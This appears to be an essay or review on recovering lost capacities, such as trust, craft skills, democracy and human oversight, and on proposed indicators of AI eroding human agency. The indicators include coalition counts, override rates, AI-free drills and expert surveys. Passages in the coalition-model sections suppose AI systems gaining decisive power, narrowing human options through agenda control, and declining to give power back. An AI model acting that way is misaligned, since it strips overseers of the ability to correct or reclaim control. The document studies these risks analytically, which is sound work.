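A shorter shock can also have lasting effects. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, relied on informers who spied on their friends and colleagues. In the 1980s, about 1% of the population were informers. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) studied how this affected East Germans after reunification in 1990. People in counties with more informers trusted strangers slightly more, but this simple comparison is misleading. The Stasi may have recruited more informers in places where people were already more trusting and active.

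To get around this, Lichter and colleagues compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. Each district's Stasi office ran its own surveillance, and some used far more informers than others, but districts could not make laws, so these neighbouring counties differed in little else. The researchers also predicted each county's number of informers from the rest of its district, to exclude purely local reasons for recruiting more. The sign of the effect then reversed, and a one standard deviation increase in informer density, which is more than a third of the average, lowered trust in strangers by about 0.10 standard deviations and the probability of voting by 4.5 percentage points.

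Lichter and colleagues found that political interest and engagement were lower where there had been more informers, both in the early 1990s and in the early 2000s. The study did not track trust year by year, so it cannot show whether trust had begun to recover.

Trust grew in West Germany after the Second World War. *The Moral Foundations of Trust* (Uslaner, 2002) cites surveys in which about one in ten West Germans said in 1948 that most people can be trusted, and more than four in ten said so by the early 1990s. No comparable survey exists from before the Nazi dictatorship, so it is unclear whether trust returned to an old level or reached a new one. The increase took more than forty years of peace, growing prosperity and stable government. American depositors regained confidence in their banks within two weeks in 1933, but they only had to believe a guarantee that their money was safe,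 while West Germans had to learn from experience that strangers and officials would usually treat them decently.

### A skill that came back from outside

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland once lost the kayak. In *The Cultural Niche* (2011), Boyd, Richerson and Henrich describe an epidemic in the 1820s that killed many of the older people, who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fish spears. (The explorer John Ross had found no kayaks among the group in 1818, so the epidemic may not be the whole explanation.) Without these tools the survivors could hardly hunt caribou or catch fish, but they could not work out how to make them again. They went without for about forty years, until a small party of Inuit migrants arrived from Baffin Island in the early 1860s and taught them how.

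Henrich had earlier proposed a general explanation for such losses in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), which discusses Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and over the following millennia bone tools and fish remains disappeared from its archaeological record. Henrich suggests that the population was too small to maintain its hardest skills.

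In his model, N learners in each generation try to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α, but the copies vary with a spread β, so a lucky or gifted learner occasionally does better than the teacher. From one generation to the next, average skill changes by

β(0.577 + ln N) − α

The more learners there are, the more likely one is to surpass the teacher. The skill therefore improves if the number of learners, N, is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577), and declines otherwise. The ratio α/β describes how hard the skill is to copy. A skill with a ratio of 8 needs about 1,700 learners to avoid decline, and one with a ratio of 9 needs about 4,500. A population of 4,000, a common estimate for Tasmania, would keep the easier skill and lose the harder one.

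N is the number of people who learn the skill, not the size of the profession. If nine in ten members of a 10,000-person profession leave a task to AI, only 1,000 learners remain, too few to sustain even the easier skill. But the change in skill does not depend on its current level, so no tipping point keeps it low. If more people took up the task again, or made contact with practitioners elsewhere, the skill would start to improve from wherever it stood.

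Archaeologists dispute both the model and the Tasmanian case. Read argued in 2006 that the island's simple tools suited the way its people lived. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) concludes that the evidence does not support a general link between population and technology. Tasmanians built bark canoes good enough to reach offshore islands, and they may have stopped fishing because seals and shellfish gave them more food for less work. If so, they had nothing to recover. The archaeological record looks much the same whether people chose to stop fishing or lost the skill, and a record of people giving up a task to AI would be similarly ambiguous.

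### Records that left out the important step

Lost technical knowledge can be hard to recover when written records are incomplete. From 1975 to 1989, the United States made a secret material code-named Fogbank for use in nuclear warheads. When it needed more in the 2000s to refurbish ageing weapons, the agency in charge no longer knew how to produce it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in 2009 that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

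Engineers built a new plant and followed what they knew of the old process, but the material did not come out right. According to an account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the material needed an impurity that had been present in one of the original ingredients, and modern cleaning methods removed it. The people who made the first batches did not know the impurity mattered, so even a complete record of the process as they understood it would have left it out. The agency succeeded in 2008, after spending $69 million on the problem.

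For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed weapons designers, who described relying on tacit knowledge, meaning judgement they had acquired on the job and could not fully write down. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if every country stopped designing and testing nuclear weapons for a generation, the last people with this knowledge would die and their successors would have to reinvent the bomb.

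MacKenzie and Spinardi point to countries that already had much of the explicit information about how to build a bomb. Soviet spies had obtained a detailed description of the American bomb, and British scientists had helped to build it, yet the Soviet Union and Britain each needed years to make their own. These delays are weaker evidence than they look, because much of that time went into producing plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi do not claim that uninvention would be permanent. People trying again would know that a bomb is possible, which nobody knew for certain in 1942, and they would have far better computers. The loss would mean delay and expense, and whether it counted as practically irreversible would depend on how badly someone wanted the weapon.

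### Democracies that recovered, and for how long

*When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) counts losses and recoveries of self-government worldwide, using an index of electoral democracy that runs from 0 to 1 and covers the years since 1900. A decline counts if the score falls by at least 0.10 in total. It counts as reversed if a rise of at least 0.10 begins within five years after the decline ends.

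By this definition, 98 (48%) of the 204 declines that had ended by 2022 were followed by a reversal. In the published version of the study (2025), which adds another year of data, the share is 52% overall and 73% for the last thirty years. In 90% of the reversals, democracy returned to roughly its earlier level or higher.

The five-year limit excludes late recoveries, so a decline that was "not reversed" may have ended in a full recovery a little later. Ghana's last elected government before the 1990s fell to a coup on December 31, 1981, and the country began to democratise again in 1992. Nord and colleagues do not count this as a reversal, because they consider the two events too far apart to belong to one process. They exclude Argentina's return to democracy in 1983, after seven years of military rule, for the same reason.

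However, the definition also includes countries that were never democracies but whose dictatorships became harsher and then relaxed again. A 2025 policy brief from V-Dem, the research institute in Sweden that produces the index, looks only at declines that began in democracies. About 80% of these ended in a breakdown of democracy, and 46% were then reversed. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no country returned to its earlier level of democracy after a breakdown if the decline had lasted more than ten years. The brief concludes that after a decade autocratic rule becomes entrenched and reversal is close to impossible.

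A low recovery rate after ten years does not prove that delay makes recovery harder. Entrenchment is a plausible cause, but the rate would also fall if some countries were more likely to recover from the start. Suppose that half of the affected countries have strong courts and parties and a 30% chance of recovering each year, while the other half have a 2% chance. In the first year, 16% of all the countries recover. After ten years, nearly all the stronger countries have recovered, and only about 3% of the remaining countries recover each year, even though no country's chances have changed.

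Recoveries have also become less durable. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) examined about twenty countries that had gone from democracy to autocracy and back since 1994. Only two, Mali and Malawi, maintained their restored level of democracy for five years, and both had ceased to be democracies by the sixth. Before 1994, about four in five such recoveries lasted at least five years. *Alarm or Caution?* (Somer and McCoy, 2026) uses a different list of 25 countries where elected governments have eroded democracy since 1990. Four regained their original quality of democracy, and only Sri Lanka has sustained it for more than five years. Sri Lanka's recovery is debatable, since Bianchi and colleagues use the country to illustrate how a recovery can fail.

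Bianchi and colleagues argue that removing an autocratic leader is often not enough to restore democracy. The leader's appointees stay in office, as in Poland, where the Constitutional Tribunal obstructed reforms after the Law and Justice party lost power in 2023. New leaders also find the powers they inherit convenient. In Zambia, President Hakainde Hichilema won in 2021 on a promise to restore democracy, but his government has since stopped opposition parties from organising. Both problems resemble hysteresis, because the damage persists after its cause has gone.

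*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) finds that democracy was declining in 44 countries at the end of 2025 and improving in 18. Ten of those 18 were reversing a recent decline.

### What the recoveries had in common

Each recovery started from something that had survived, and someone had both a reason to rebuild and the means to do so.

| Loss | What had survived | Who could rebuild | Result |
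|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in American banks, 1933 | The banks, their staff and the cash | The federal government | Recovery within weeks |
| The Polar Inuit's kayak | Kayak builders on Baffin Island | The whole community, once it had teachers | Recovery after about 40 years |
| Fogbank | Incomplete records and the old warheads | A government with a large budget | Recovery after several years and $69 million |
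| Democracy after a breakdown | Parties, judges and voters used to elections | A united opposition | Recovery within a few years in about half of cases, but recently seldom lasting |
| Trust among groups hit hardest by the slave trade | More trusting groups nearby | Nobody in particular | Still lower after about 100 years |

Living practitioners seem to help more than records in recovering a lost skill. A few migrants restored the kayak to people whose culture had once had it but who had failed to reconstruct it. Fogbank's engineers struggled despite having some documents and a modern laboratory. Money and persistence can make up for poor records, but only if someone is willing to pay, and few lost skills matter as much to a government as those needed for its nuclear warheads.

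The Polar Inuit had a motive to recover kayak-making but needed someone who still knew how. A boatbuilder can teach that skill in a season, but teaching is not enough to restore trust when other people may still cheat. Trust returns when people have good reason for it, so someone has to make institutions more reliable first. V-Dem's brief finds that successful reversals of democratic decline usually involved courts that had stayed independent, reasonably fair elections, and parties and civic groups that worked together. If an autocrat has already dismantled the courts and the electoral commission, the opposition has far fewer means of reversing the decline.

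These are only a few cases, and they differ in so many ways that nobody could estimate from them how much each condition contributes.

### Losing the outside source

The Polar Inuit could recover their boatbuilding skill because the epidemic in Greenland did not reach the boatbuilders of Baffin Island. If people all over the world use AI for the same tasks, every society could lose the same skill at about the same time.

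Suppose each of ten countries has a 30% chance of losing a skill within a generation. If their chances are independent, the probability that all ten lose it is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If all ten adopt the same tools under the same pressures, and so keep or lose the skill together, the probability is 30%. The real figure would lie in between, since countries differ in their laws, wages and speed of AI adoption. But each country's own risk is 30% in both cases, so a government that studied only its own hospitals or courts would not notice that the skill had become much more likely to disappear from all ten countries.

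Besides another country, the outside source could be a hospital that keeps some wards free of AI, a religious community that avoids it, or people who practise for pleasure. Chess players, for example, have kept studying the game for decades after computers became better at it. But useful skills that few people practise for pleasure, such as auditing pension funds, are the most likely to disappear everywhere.

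AI could also replace the missing teacher. A model can learn from more manuals than any group of migrants could carry, and it can coach each beginner for as long as needed. In the Turkish school experiment, a chatbot that gave hints at least did not harm learning. AI teaching should work best where learners can test the result themselves, for example by seeing whether a kayak floats or using a computer to check a proof.

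AI would be less useful for recovering knowledge that nobody wrote down. Fogbank's records did not mention the crucial impurity, so an AI system trained on them could not have identified it for engineers on the first day, as an experienced colleague sometimes can. It might have helped them find the impurity faster by suggesting experiments.

Human oversight could also be hard to recover. People who could no longer judge an AI's work would have to learn how from AI, and they could not easily tell whether the lessons left out the kinds of error that the AI itself makes. Stored cases with known answers, such as old scans from patients whose diagnosis later became certain, would help because trainees could test themselves on these without trusting the AI. But someone would have to collect the cases while reliable human judgements were still available, and the cases would gradually become less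 useful as new diseases and equipment appeared.

A willing teacher also would not give anyone a reason to learn. The Polar Inuit badly needed kayaks, but a ministry satisfied with its AI's decisions may not want even free lessons.

### Losses that nobody recorded

The best-known lost skills are mostly ones that somebody recovered. The loss of Fogbank became public knowledge because the government needed the material again and auditors looked into the delay. If the government had retired the old warheads instead, the knowledge of how to make Fogbank would still have disappeared, but nobody would have had reason to notice. Historians know of the Polar Inuit's loss largely because explorers met them and the migrants' descendants passed on the story of the journey. A small group that lost its boats and then died out would probably have left no such account. Famous cases therefore make lost skills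 look easier to recover than they are.

The bias may run in the opposite direction for trust. Researchers who study the legacy of slavery or surveillance choose events that seem likely to have had lasting effects, and finding mistrust a century later attracts more attention than finding none. Societies may have recovered within a few years from many other betrayals that no one studied.

Nord and colleagues avoid most of this problem by counting every case under a fixed rule. Even so, 40 declines were still under way when their data ended in 2022, with outcomes not yet known. Skills could be tracked in a similar way, by listing them while people still practise them and then following the whole list. The British charity Heritage Crafts has done this for traditional crafts since 2017. Its first list classed the making of sieves and riddles (coarse sieves for soil or grain) as extinct in Britain,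 but newcomers have since revived it. The list also included the making of hand-stitched cricket balls, which had no such revival and would be missing from a collection of comebacks.

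## Indicators proposed for tracking the loss

Researchers have recently begun to propose indicators, measurable quantities meant to show how much of a capacity remains or how near a tipping point is. No one can measure a society's ability to run its own affairs as directly as Heritage Crafts can track a craft, by counting the people who still practise it. Most of the proposed indicators concern people's power to make and correct decisions, and fewer concern trust and shared knowledge.

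### Counting the groups that can decide

The most precise proposal comes from RAND, an American policy research institute. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement settles an outcome whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would make it no longer decisive. The paper proposes tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

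Suppose a panel of five people decides benefit appeals by majority vote. Any three members can settle a case, so there are ten minimal coalitions. The agency that runs the panel then replaces the members with AI systems, one at a time.

| AI members | Minimal coalitions of people only | Mixed | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
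| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI members, people still hold a majority of the votes, but all three must agree to decide a case without AI. With a third AI member, people can no longer do this, and the AI systems can decide cases by themselves. The number and size of the minimal coalitions never change, so the shift is visible only in who belongs to them.

Moon and Boudreaux want to use such metrics to detect acceleration, but the counts can be misleading. Although the agency replaces members at a steady pace, the number of all-human coalitions falls by six, then three, then one. The erosion seems to slow just as people are about to lose the power to decide without AI. This pattern comes from the arithmetic of combinations and is not evidence for or against feedback.

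The count also treats the members as independent, but two AI systems built on the same model would probably vote alike. If they always agreed and the three people voted at random, the panel's decision would match the pair's vote 87.5% of the time, because the pair would lose only when all three people opposed it. The decision would match each person's vote 62.5% of the time, compared with about 69% on a panel of five people voting independently.

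Moon and Boudreaux distinguish three pathways by which AI erodes human agency. Two of these are human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part in decisions, and AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power. The agency did both when it replaced people with AI, but it could instead have kept all five people and added two AI members. A majority would then require four of the seven members, and five of the 35 possible four-member majorities would consist only of people.

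In the third pathway, agenda control, AI can limit voters' options without having a vote itself. Suppose the panel chooses a new director from twenty applicants, and an AI system first draws up a shortlist of three. All five voters are human, so a count of the votes still gives ten all-human coalitions. But if the panel must choose from the shortlist, it can appoint only someone the AI has selected. Counting both stages, every minimal coalition consists of the AI and three people. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this pathway the most subtle, because people would not know about the options the AI had left out.

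### The far end of a scale

The model has a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Moon and Boudreaux treat reaching this state as irreversible and suggest monitoring how far away it is.

This definition does not distinguish people from AI, so the number of minimal coalitions is informative only when their membership is also known. An American criminal jury must reach a unanimous verdict, so its twelve members form a single minimal coalition, but this is not a loss of human agency. A panel of five AI systems that decides by majority has ten minimal coalitions, so it is not at the end state, even though it has no human members.

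The end state also does not have to be permanent. A shopkeeper who lets an AI system choose all the stock has reached it for those choices, but can take them back tomorrow because the shopkeeper still decides who chooses. The end state would be much harder to leave if "all choices" included the choice of who decides. People could then regain control only if the AI agreed or if they broke the rules, for example by cutting off its electricity.

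Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to return from the end state. AI systems in control might not give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions might be too complex and expensive. Coalition counts can help track the first if they cover decisions about who holds decision-making power, but they do not measure skill or cost. For example, they would not show that a country had lost its last competent reviewers of AI's work if people still held every vote.

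*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats the loss of human influence as permanent when people have no realistic way to restore it. Delegating decisions to AI does not by itself make the loss permanent, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. On this view, the formal end state is the far end of a scale of delegation, and a society could reach it and still return, or lose the ability to return long before reaching it.

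Moon and Boudreaux also recommend considering minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes fields such as democratic government and military operations. For the appeals panel, a rule might require at least one all-human coalition, which would limit AI to two seats. This limit would reflect a judgement about legitimacy and safety rather than an estimate of where a tipping point lies.

### Override rates

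Boudreaux also suggests tracking simpler trends in how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide a range of decisions AI handles. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models might affect human decision-making.

Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose an AI system gives wrong advice in 10% of cases, and reviewers catch 80% of its mistakes and never reject good advice. They override the AI in 8% of cases. A few years later, the override rate has fallen to 1.6%. The AI may now be wrong in only 2% of cases while reviewers still catch 80% of its mistakes, so they miss mistakes in 0.4% of cases. Or the AI may not have improved and reviewers may now catch only 16% of its mistakes, so they miss mistakes in 8.4% of cases.

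An organisation can distinguish these explanations by planting known mistakes among the ordinary cases and counting how many of the mistakes reviewers catch. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands measured oversight more directly than its users' approval rate did.

### Dashboards and indices

*Tracking AI Influence* is a public website intended to monitor AI's growing role in the economy, culture and society, a subject drawn from the gradual disempowerment scenario.

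Kulveit and colleagues, who introduced that scenario, argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. If so, researchers could track the share of national income that goes to wages, the share of tax revenue that comes from workers, and the share of popular books and films that people make. The first two already appear in economic statistics, but they can change for reasons unrelated to AI. They could also stay high until employers were ready to replace many workers at once.

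*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single index of how much power groups such as AI companies, governments and the public have over AI, and over one another through AI. The index would combine several dimensions of power, including where it comes from, how a group uses it and how far it extends. The proposal is still mainly a framework, and the paper recommends that experts and affected groups choose the final indicators through repeated surveys and discussions.

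The index measures only the power that a group exercises over others. It excludes what political theorists call dispositional power, the capacity a group has whether or not it uses it. This makes the index less useful for judging reversibility. A hospital that could work without AI but never does so has this kind of unused capacity, and losing it might not change the index.

Combining many indicators into one number can also hide a serious loss. For example, an index might average scores for trust, shared knowledge, oversight and public services, each starting at 80 out of 100. If oversight falls to 20 while the other three rise to 95, the average falls only to about 76. An index meant to warn of permanent losses should therefore include its lowest score as well as its average.

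Kim and colleagues also review existing AI indices. Stanford's AI Index scores countries in eight areas, including research, education and public opinion. Other indices assess how ready governments and companies are to adopt AI, how AI affects the economy, or how much developers disclose about their models. None is designed to measure whether a society can still pool knowledge, recognise sources that deserve trust or correct AI's decisions.

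Some proposed quantities cannot yet be measured. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a "capability–control gap", the capabilities of AI systems minus society's ability to understand, monitor and stop them. They acknowledge that neither capabilities nor control has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate the gap. They also point out that the gap may grow while control remains adequate, or stay constant at a level that is already unsafe.

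### What adoption figures leave out

The main objection to measuring AI's influence by how much people use it is that the same amount of use can empower one person and disempower another. Boudreaux reports that AI has in many ways increased his own agency, because he can now write apps and build simulations he never expected to be able to make. He would look the same in usage statistics as a programmer who used to write such software unaided and now accepts code he cannot understand.

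In the Turkish school experiment, a chatbot that gave answers harmed learning and one that gave hints did not. A survey of how many students used a chatbot would not have shown this difference.

Adoption figures are still useful for showing which professions deserve a closer look, and an organisation that uses no AI for a task is not losing the skill to AI. To learn how AI use affects people, researchers need to interview them about why they delegate, check whether they notice planted mistakes, and test what they can do unaided. Boudreaux tries to protect his judgement by setting out his ideas before he asks a model anything. A study could have people do the same, then compare their initial ideas with their final decisions to see how often AI changes their minds and whether the changes are improvements.

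### Asking experts

When measurements are scarce, researchers can ask experts for their judgment. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

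For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. Catastrophic harm, the highest level, could mean over a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or a global collapse of democracy. The experts made one forecast assuming business as usual and another assuming governments and organisations took practical, cost-effective precautions.

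One of the 24 risks was the loss of human agency, which includes people delegating key decisions to AI and their mental abilities weakening. Of the 272 experts, 127 claimed relevant expertise. On average, experts put the chance of this risk causing catastrophic harm by 2030 at between 5% and 10%, even with precautions. They did not place it among the five most severe risks under business as usual, but they did include two related risks, the centralisation of power (an 18% chance of catastrophe) and false information (about 13%).

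Saeri and colleagues report that experts' median ratings of expected harm clustered around the middle level, "substantial", but that experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe. The experts disagreed most about risks that have no historical record.

The comments on human agency show that experts also had different harms in mind, so an average of their answers combines forecasts of quite different events. One gave catastrophe a 10% chance under business as usual and 5% with precautions, citing gradual disempowerment. Another gave a 10% chance to severe harm, the level below catastrophe, and worried about suicides among people who rely on AI for emotional support. A third expected society to become so dependent on a network of AI agents that it could not switch them off to investigate a problem. The experts also disagreed about who was mainly to blame, with one naming the user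 and another the developer.

Saeri and colleagues warn that their experts specialise in AI risk but have no record of accurate forecasting, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. The experts also saw one another's answers between rounds, so their final ratings are not independent.

The severity scale does not measure slow losses well. It describes deaths, financial damage and violations of rights, but has no separate entry for a skill that nobody can restore. In the country that loses one of its forty experts each year, 35 would remain after five years and the work would still get done. An expert rating severity could correctly predict little harm by 2030 even though the country was on course to lose the skill for good. This may help to explain why overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the raters' top concerns but only twentieth in severity. Saeri and colleagues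 suggest that the raters may have had concerns that the scale did not fully capture.

Saeri and colleagues note that repeated surveys of experts could show how their opinions change as AI advances. But a widely reported accident might make experts more worried even if no capacity had declined, so their opinions cannot replace measurements.

### Amount, feedback and recovery

An indicator can measure how much of a capacity is left, how strongly its loss reinforces itself, or how well people could restore it. Nearly all the proposed indicators measure how much is left.

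| Indicator | What it measures | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of decisive coalitions (Moon and Boudreaux) | Amount of formal human control | People keep their votes but accept whatever the AI recommends |
| Override rate (RAND) | Amount of correction by people | It falls both when AI improves and when reviewers stop looking |
| AI's share of work or culture | Amount of activity without AI | It treats helpful and harmful uses alike |
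| Power of different groups (Kim and colleagues) | Amount of power in use | It leaves out unused capacity |
| Expert forecasts (Saeri and colleagues) | Expected harm within five years | Slow losses cause little harm until later |
| Joint changes in delegation and unaided skill | Strength of feedback | The strength may change as AI improves |
| Performance when AI is withdrawn | Ability to recover | A short test may miss slow relearning |

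The amount that remains can look healthy until very late, as it did in the imaginary profession where everyone still read closely while the tipping point rose. An indicator can also miss a decline by measuring the wrong thing. In the country with forty experts, measuring the quality of their work would not reveal the decline, but counting the experts each year would.

To measure the strength of feedback, researchers would have to track both people's unaided skill and how much they delegate to AI. For example, doctors might delegate 6 percentage points more of their cases when their unaided test scores fall by 10 points, and lose 5 points when they delegate 10 percentage points more. An initial 10-point fall would then cause a further fall of 3 points, followed by smaller ones, for a total loss of about 14 points. If the doctors later became more willing to delegate, so that a 10-point fall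 led them to delegate 24 percentage points more, the second fall would be 12 points and the decline would grow with each round. Their scores could be the same at the start of both declines, so scores alone would not distinguish the two cases at that point.

A hospital group could estimate both effects with experiments. It could give refresher training to randomly chosen departments and see whether they then delegated less, and it could vary other departments' access to AI and track their unaided scores. These experiments would be slow and expensive, which is one reason some researchers look for statistical warning signs in existing data.

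### A day without AI

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. They note that this would require people with the necessary expertise, knowledge of how the institution works, and procedures for deliberating. An organisation could test all three directly by working without AI for a set period.

For example, a hospital department might have ten radiologists who read 300 scans a day with AI and must read at least 100 to cover urgent cases. During the drill, the radiologists cannot see the AI's results. The AI still reads every scan in the background, and a separate doctor steps in if it finds something urgent that they have missed. The hospital also includes some old scans with known diagnoses so that it can measure accuracy without relying on the AI's results.

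The department reads 150 scans at its usual accuracy, which is enough to cover urgent cases. The five senior radiologists read 24 each, and the five who trained with AI read 6 each. If the seniors retired and their replacements performed like the younger group, the department would read 60. The hospital should therefore report results separately for people who once worked without AI and people who never did.

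A one-day drill measures what people can do right away, which may be much less than they could do after some practice. To measure recovery, the hospital could have the younger radiologists work without AI for two months. If they improved from 6 scans a day to 12, a department of ten such doctors could read 120 a day, enough for urgent cases. The loss of skill would then be reversible within two months, provided the hospital could find cover in the meantime. If they were still at 6, the hospital would need longer training or outside teachers, and should arrange this before the senior radiologists left.

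Besides individual skill, the drill should test whether someone knows who may order the AI switched off, where the paper forms are and how to get records that normally only the AI system searches. It should sometimes start without notice, since staff who have a month to prepare may perform better than they would in a real failure. Where this would be unsafe, the hospital could announce the week but not the day.

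A successful drill without AI in one hospital could give false reassurance about a whole country. The hospital might rely on experienced doctors from a neighbouring town, who would be unavailable if every hospital had to work without AI at once. A health service could allow for this by testing several hospitals at the same time and forbidding them to borrow staff.

Drills are less suitable for trust and shared knowledge. A hospital can order its staff to work without AI, but no one can order people to return to a programming forum and answer questions, or make citizens trust a newspaper. Researchers would have to rely on chance interruptions, such as a long AI outage, or on small experiments that offer people a reason to share what they know.

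An organisation that passes a drill has shown that it could return to human work, but it might still choose not to. Its managers might accept the delays for a day but not for a year. If they keep postponing the drill because the department cannot spare the AI for an afternoon, the organisation may already find going back too disruptive.

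## Whether statistics can warn of an approaching tipping point

An indicator of remaining capacity can look healthy until very late, and the thresholds in the models of skill loss depend on invented numbers. Some researchers hope to avoid both problems by looking for signs that a system is recovering more slowly from small disturbances, which does not require knowing where its threshold lies.

### Slower recovery

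After a small disturbance, balancing feedback pulls a stable system back to its usual state. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) explains that this pull weakens as a system approaches certain kinds of tipping point, and vanishes at the tipping point. As the pull weakens, the system recovers more slowly, which is called critical slowing down.

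In the equation for the close-reading profession, practice at its full level recovers from a small dip at a rate of 1 − a, where a is the tipping point. When the AI summarising tool raised a from 0.4 to 0.5, the recovery rate fell from 0.6 to 0.5. It would reach zero at a = 1, where the practice collapses.

Researchers can seldom disturb a whole society and time its recovery, but scandals, elections and bad news disturb it constantly. Slower recovery changes the resulting fluctuations in two ways. Each reading resembles the last more closely, because more of the old disturbance is still there. The fluctuations also grow, because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded. If r is the recovery rate and s the strength of the random shocks, then

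correlation between readings = e^(−r × interval)

variance = s²/(2r)

| Recovery rate per year | Time for half a disturbance to fade | Correlation between yearly readings | Variance, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.7 years | 0.37 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 0.61 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 years | 0.90 | 10 |

The variance also rises if the shocks get stronger. Trust would fluctuate more in a more turbulent decade even if people recovered from each scandal as quickly as before. The correlation does not depend on the strength of the shocks, s, so it is usually the better guide.

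### Collapses that happen by chance

Scheffer and colleagues cite an analysis of eight abrupt changes in the ancient climate, including the one about 34 million years ago that left Antarctica covered in ice. The correlation between successive readings rose before all eight. But the researchers had chosen these cases because the climate changed abruptly, and *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) shows that choosing cases this way can itself produce such a rise.

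One study simulated animal populations that die out if they fall below a certain size. Conditions stayed constant, so no population was drifting towards a tipping point, but random births and deaths still carried 266 populations below the threshold. In the records just before these collapses, variance and correlation were more likely to rise than in a random sample of the simulations.

A stable population collapses by chance only after an unlucky run of losses. During the run, each reading is close to the previous one and far from the usual level, which raises the variance and the correlation between successive readings. Someone who studied only the collapsed populations would conclude that these increases were signs of worsening conditions, although conditions had not changed.

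Boettiger and Hastings compare this with a mistake prosecutors make in court. An innocent person may have a tiny chance of matching a witness's description, but in a city of millions several innocent people may match it. Similarly, a long historical record will contain some collapses that happened by chance.

Experiments avoid this bias because researchers choose the systems before they know what will happen. For example, the 2012 study *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience* used many laboratory populations of yeast and located their tipping point directly. Near that point, fluctuations became larger and lasted longer, as the theory predicts.

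*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes a similar result in a whole lake. Researchers added top predators to the lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the food web finished changing. However, the change was already under way by then, so someone hoping to prevent it might have had much less than a year to act.

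### Pueblo builders, voters and vaccines

Researchers have rarely tried the method on societies. One of the most ambitious attempts, *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021), used tree rings in old building timber from the American Southwest. The rings show how many of the recovered timbers came from trees felled in each year between about 500 and 1300.

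Building slumped five times during these centuries, mostly as people adopted new kinds of settlement, architecture and pottery. Before four of the slumps, the correlation between tree felling in one year and the next had been rising for decades. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues estimate a 0.4% probability of such a pattern arising by chance. The exception was the last slump, when the remaining farmers left the region during a severe downturn in the climate.

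Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues suggest that people were losing faith in their old way of life, but tree felling is a very indirect measure of that. The selection problem remains, since every period they analysed ended in a slump. They calculated the 0.4% by comparing the real data with randomised data, which does not correct for this. A stronger test would include equally long periods that did not end in a slump.

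Chung, Chew and Lai (2016), in *Critical Transitions in Public Opinion*, looked for the same signal, critical slowing down, in American politics. California and 17 other states had turned away from the Republicans by 1992 and did not return in 2000, although the party had recovered elsewhere. Chung and colleagues interpret this as hysteresis. They report finding critical slowing down in presidential approval ratings between March and October 1991, but not in three later periods.

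This is weak evidence, because Chung and colleagues looked for the signal after they knew about the shift. President George H. W. Bush's approval was also falling in 1991 from a peak after the Gulf War, and a steady fall makes successive readings similar even if recovery has not slowed. California's voters may have stayed away partly because the state's population had changed. Chung and colleagues also used their model to look ahead to the 2016 election, and wrote that the Republican candidate could lose with 175 to 228 electoral votes if President Obama's approval rating held. The rating held, but Donald Trump won the election with 304 electoral votes.

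Attitudes to vaccination are a closer parallel to trust in institutions. *Critical Dynamics In Population Vaccinating Behavior* analysed tweets and internet searches about measles in California and the United States. Critical slowing down became more pronounced for several years before the measles outbreak at Disneyland in 2014 and 2015, while fewer people were getting vaccinated. After the outbreak, recovery from small disturbances sped up again, which the study attributes to people moving away from the tipping point.

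If that is right, the signal was a true warning of a collapse that balancing feedback prevented. But the same data also fit a false alarm followed by a return to normal. Since vaccination did not collapse, the data are not enough to determine how near the tipping point was.

### How long the record must be

Suppose a polling firm measures trust in the courts once a year for forty years. The recovery rate is 1.0 a year in the first twenty years and 0.5 in the next twenty, so the true correlation between one year's survey and the next rises from 0.37 to 0.61.

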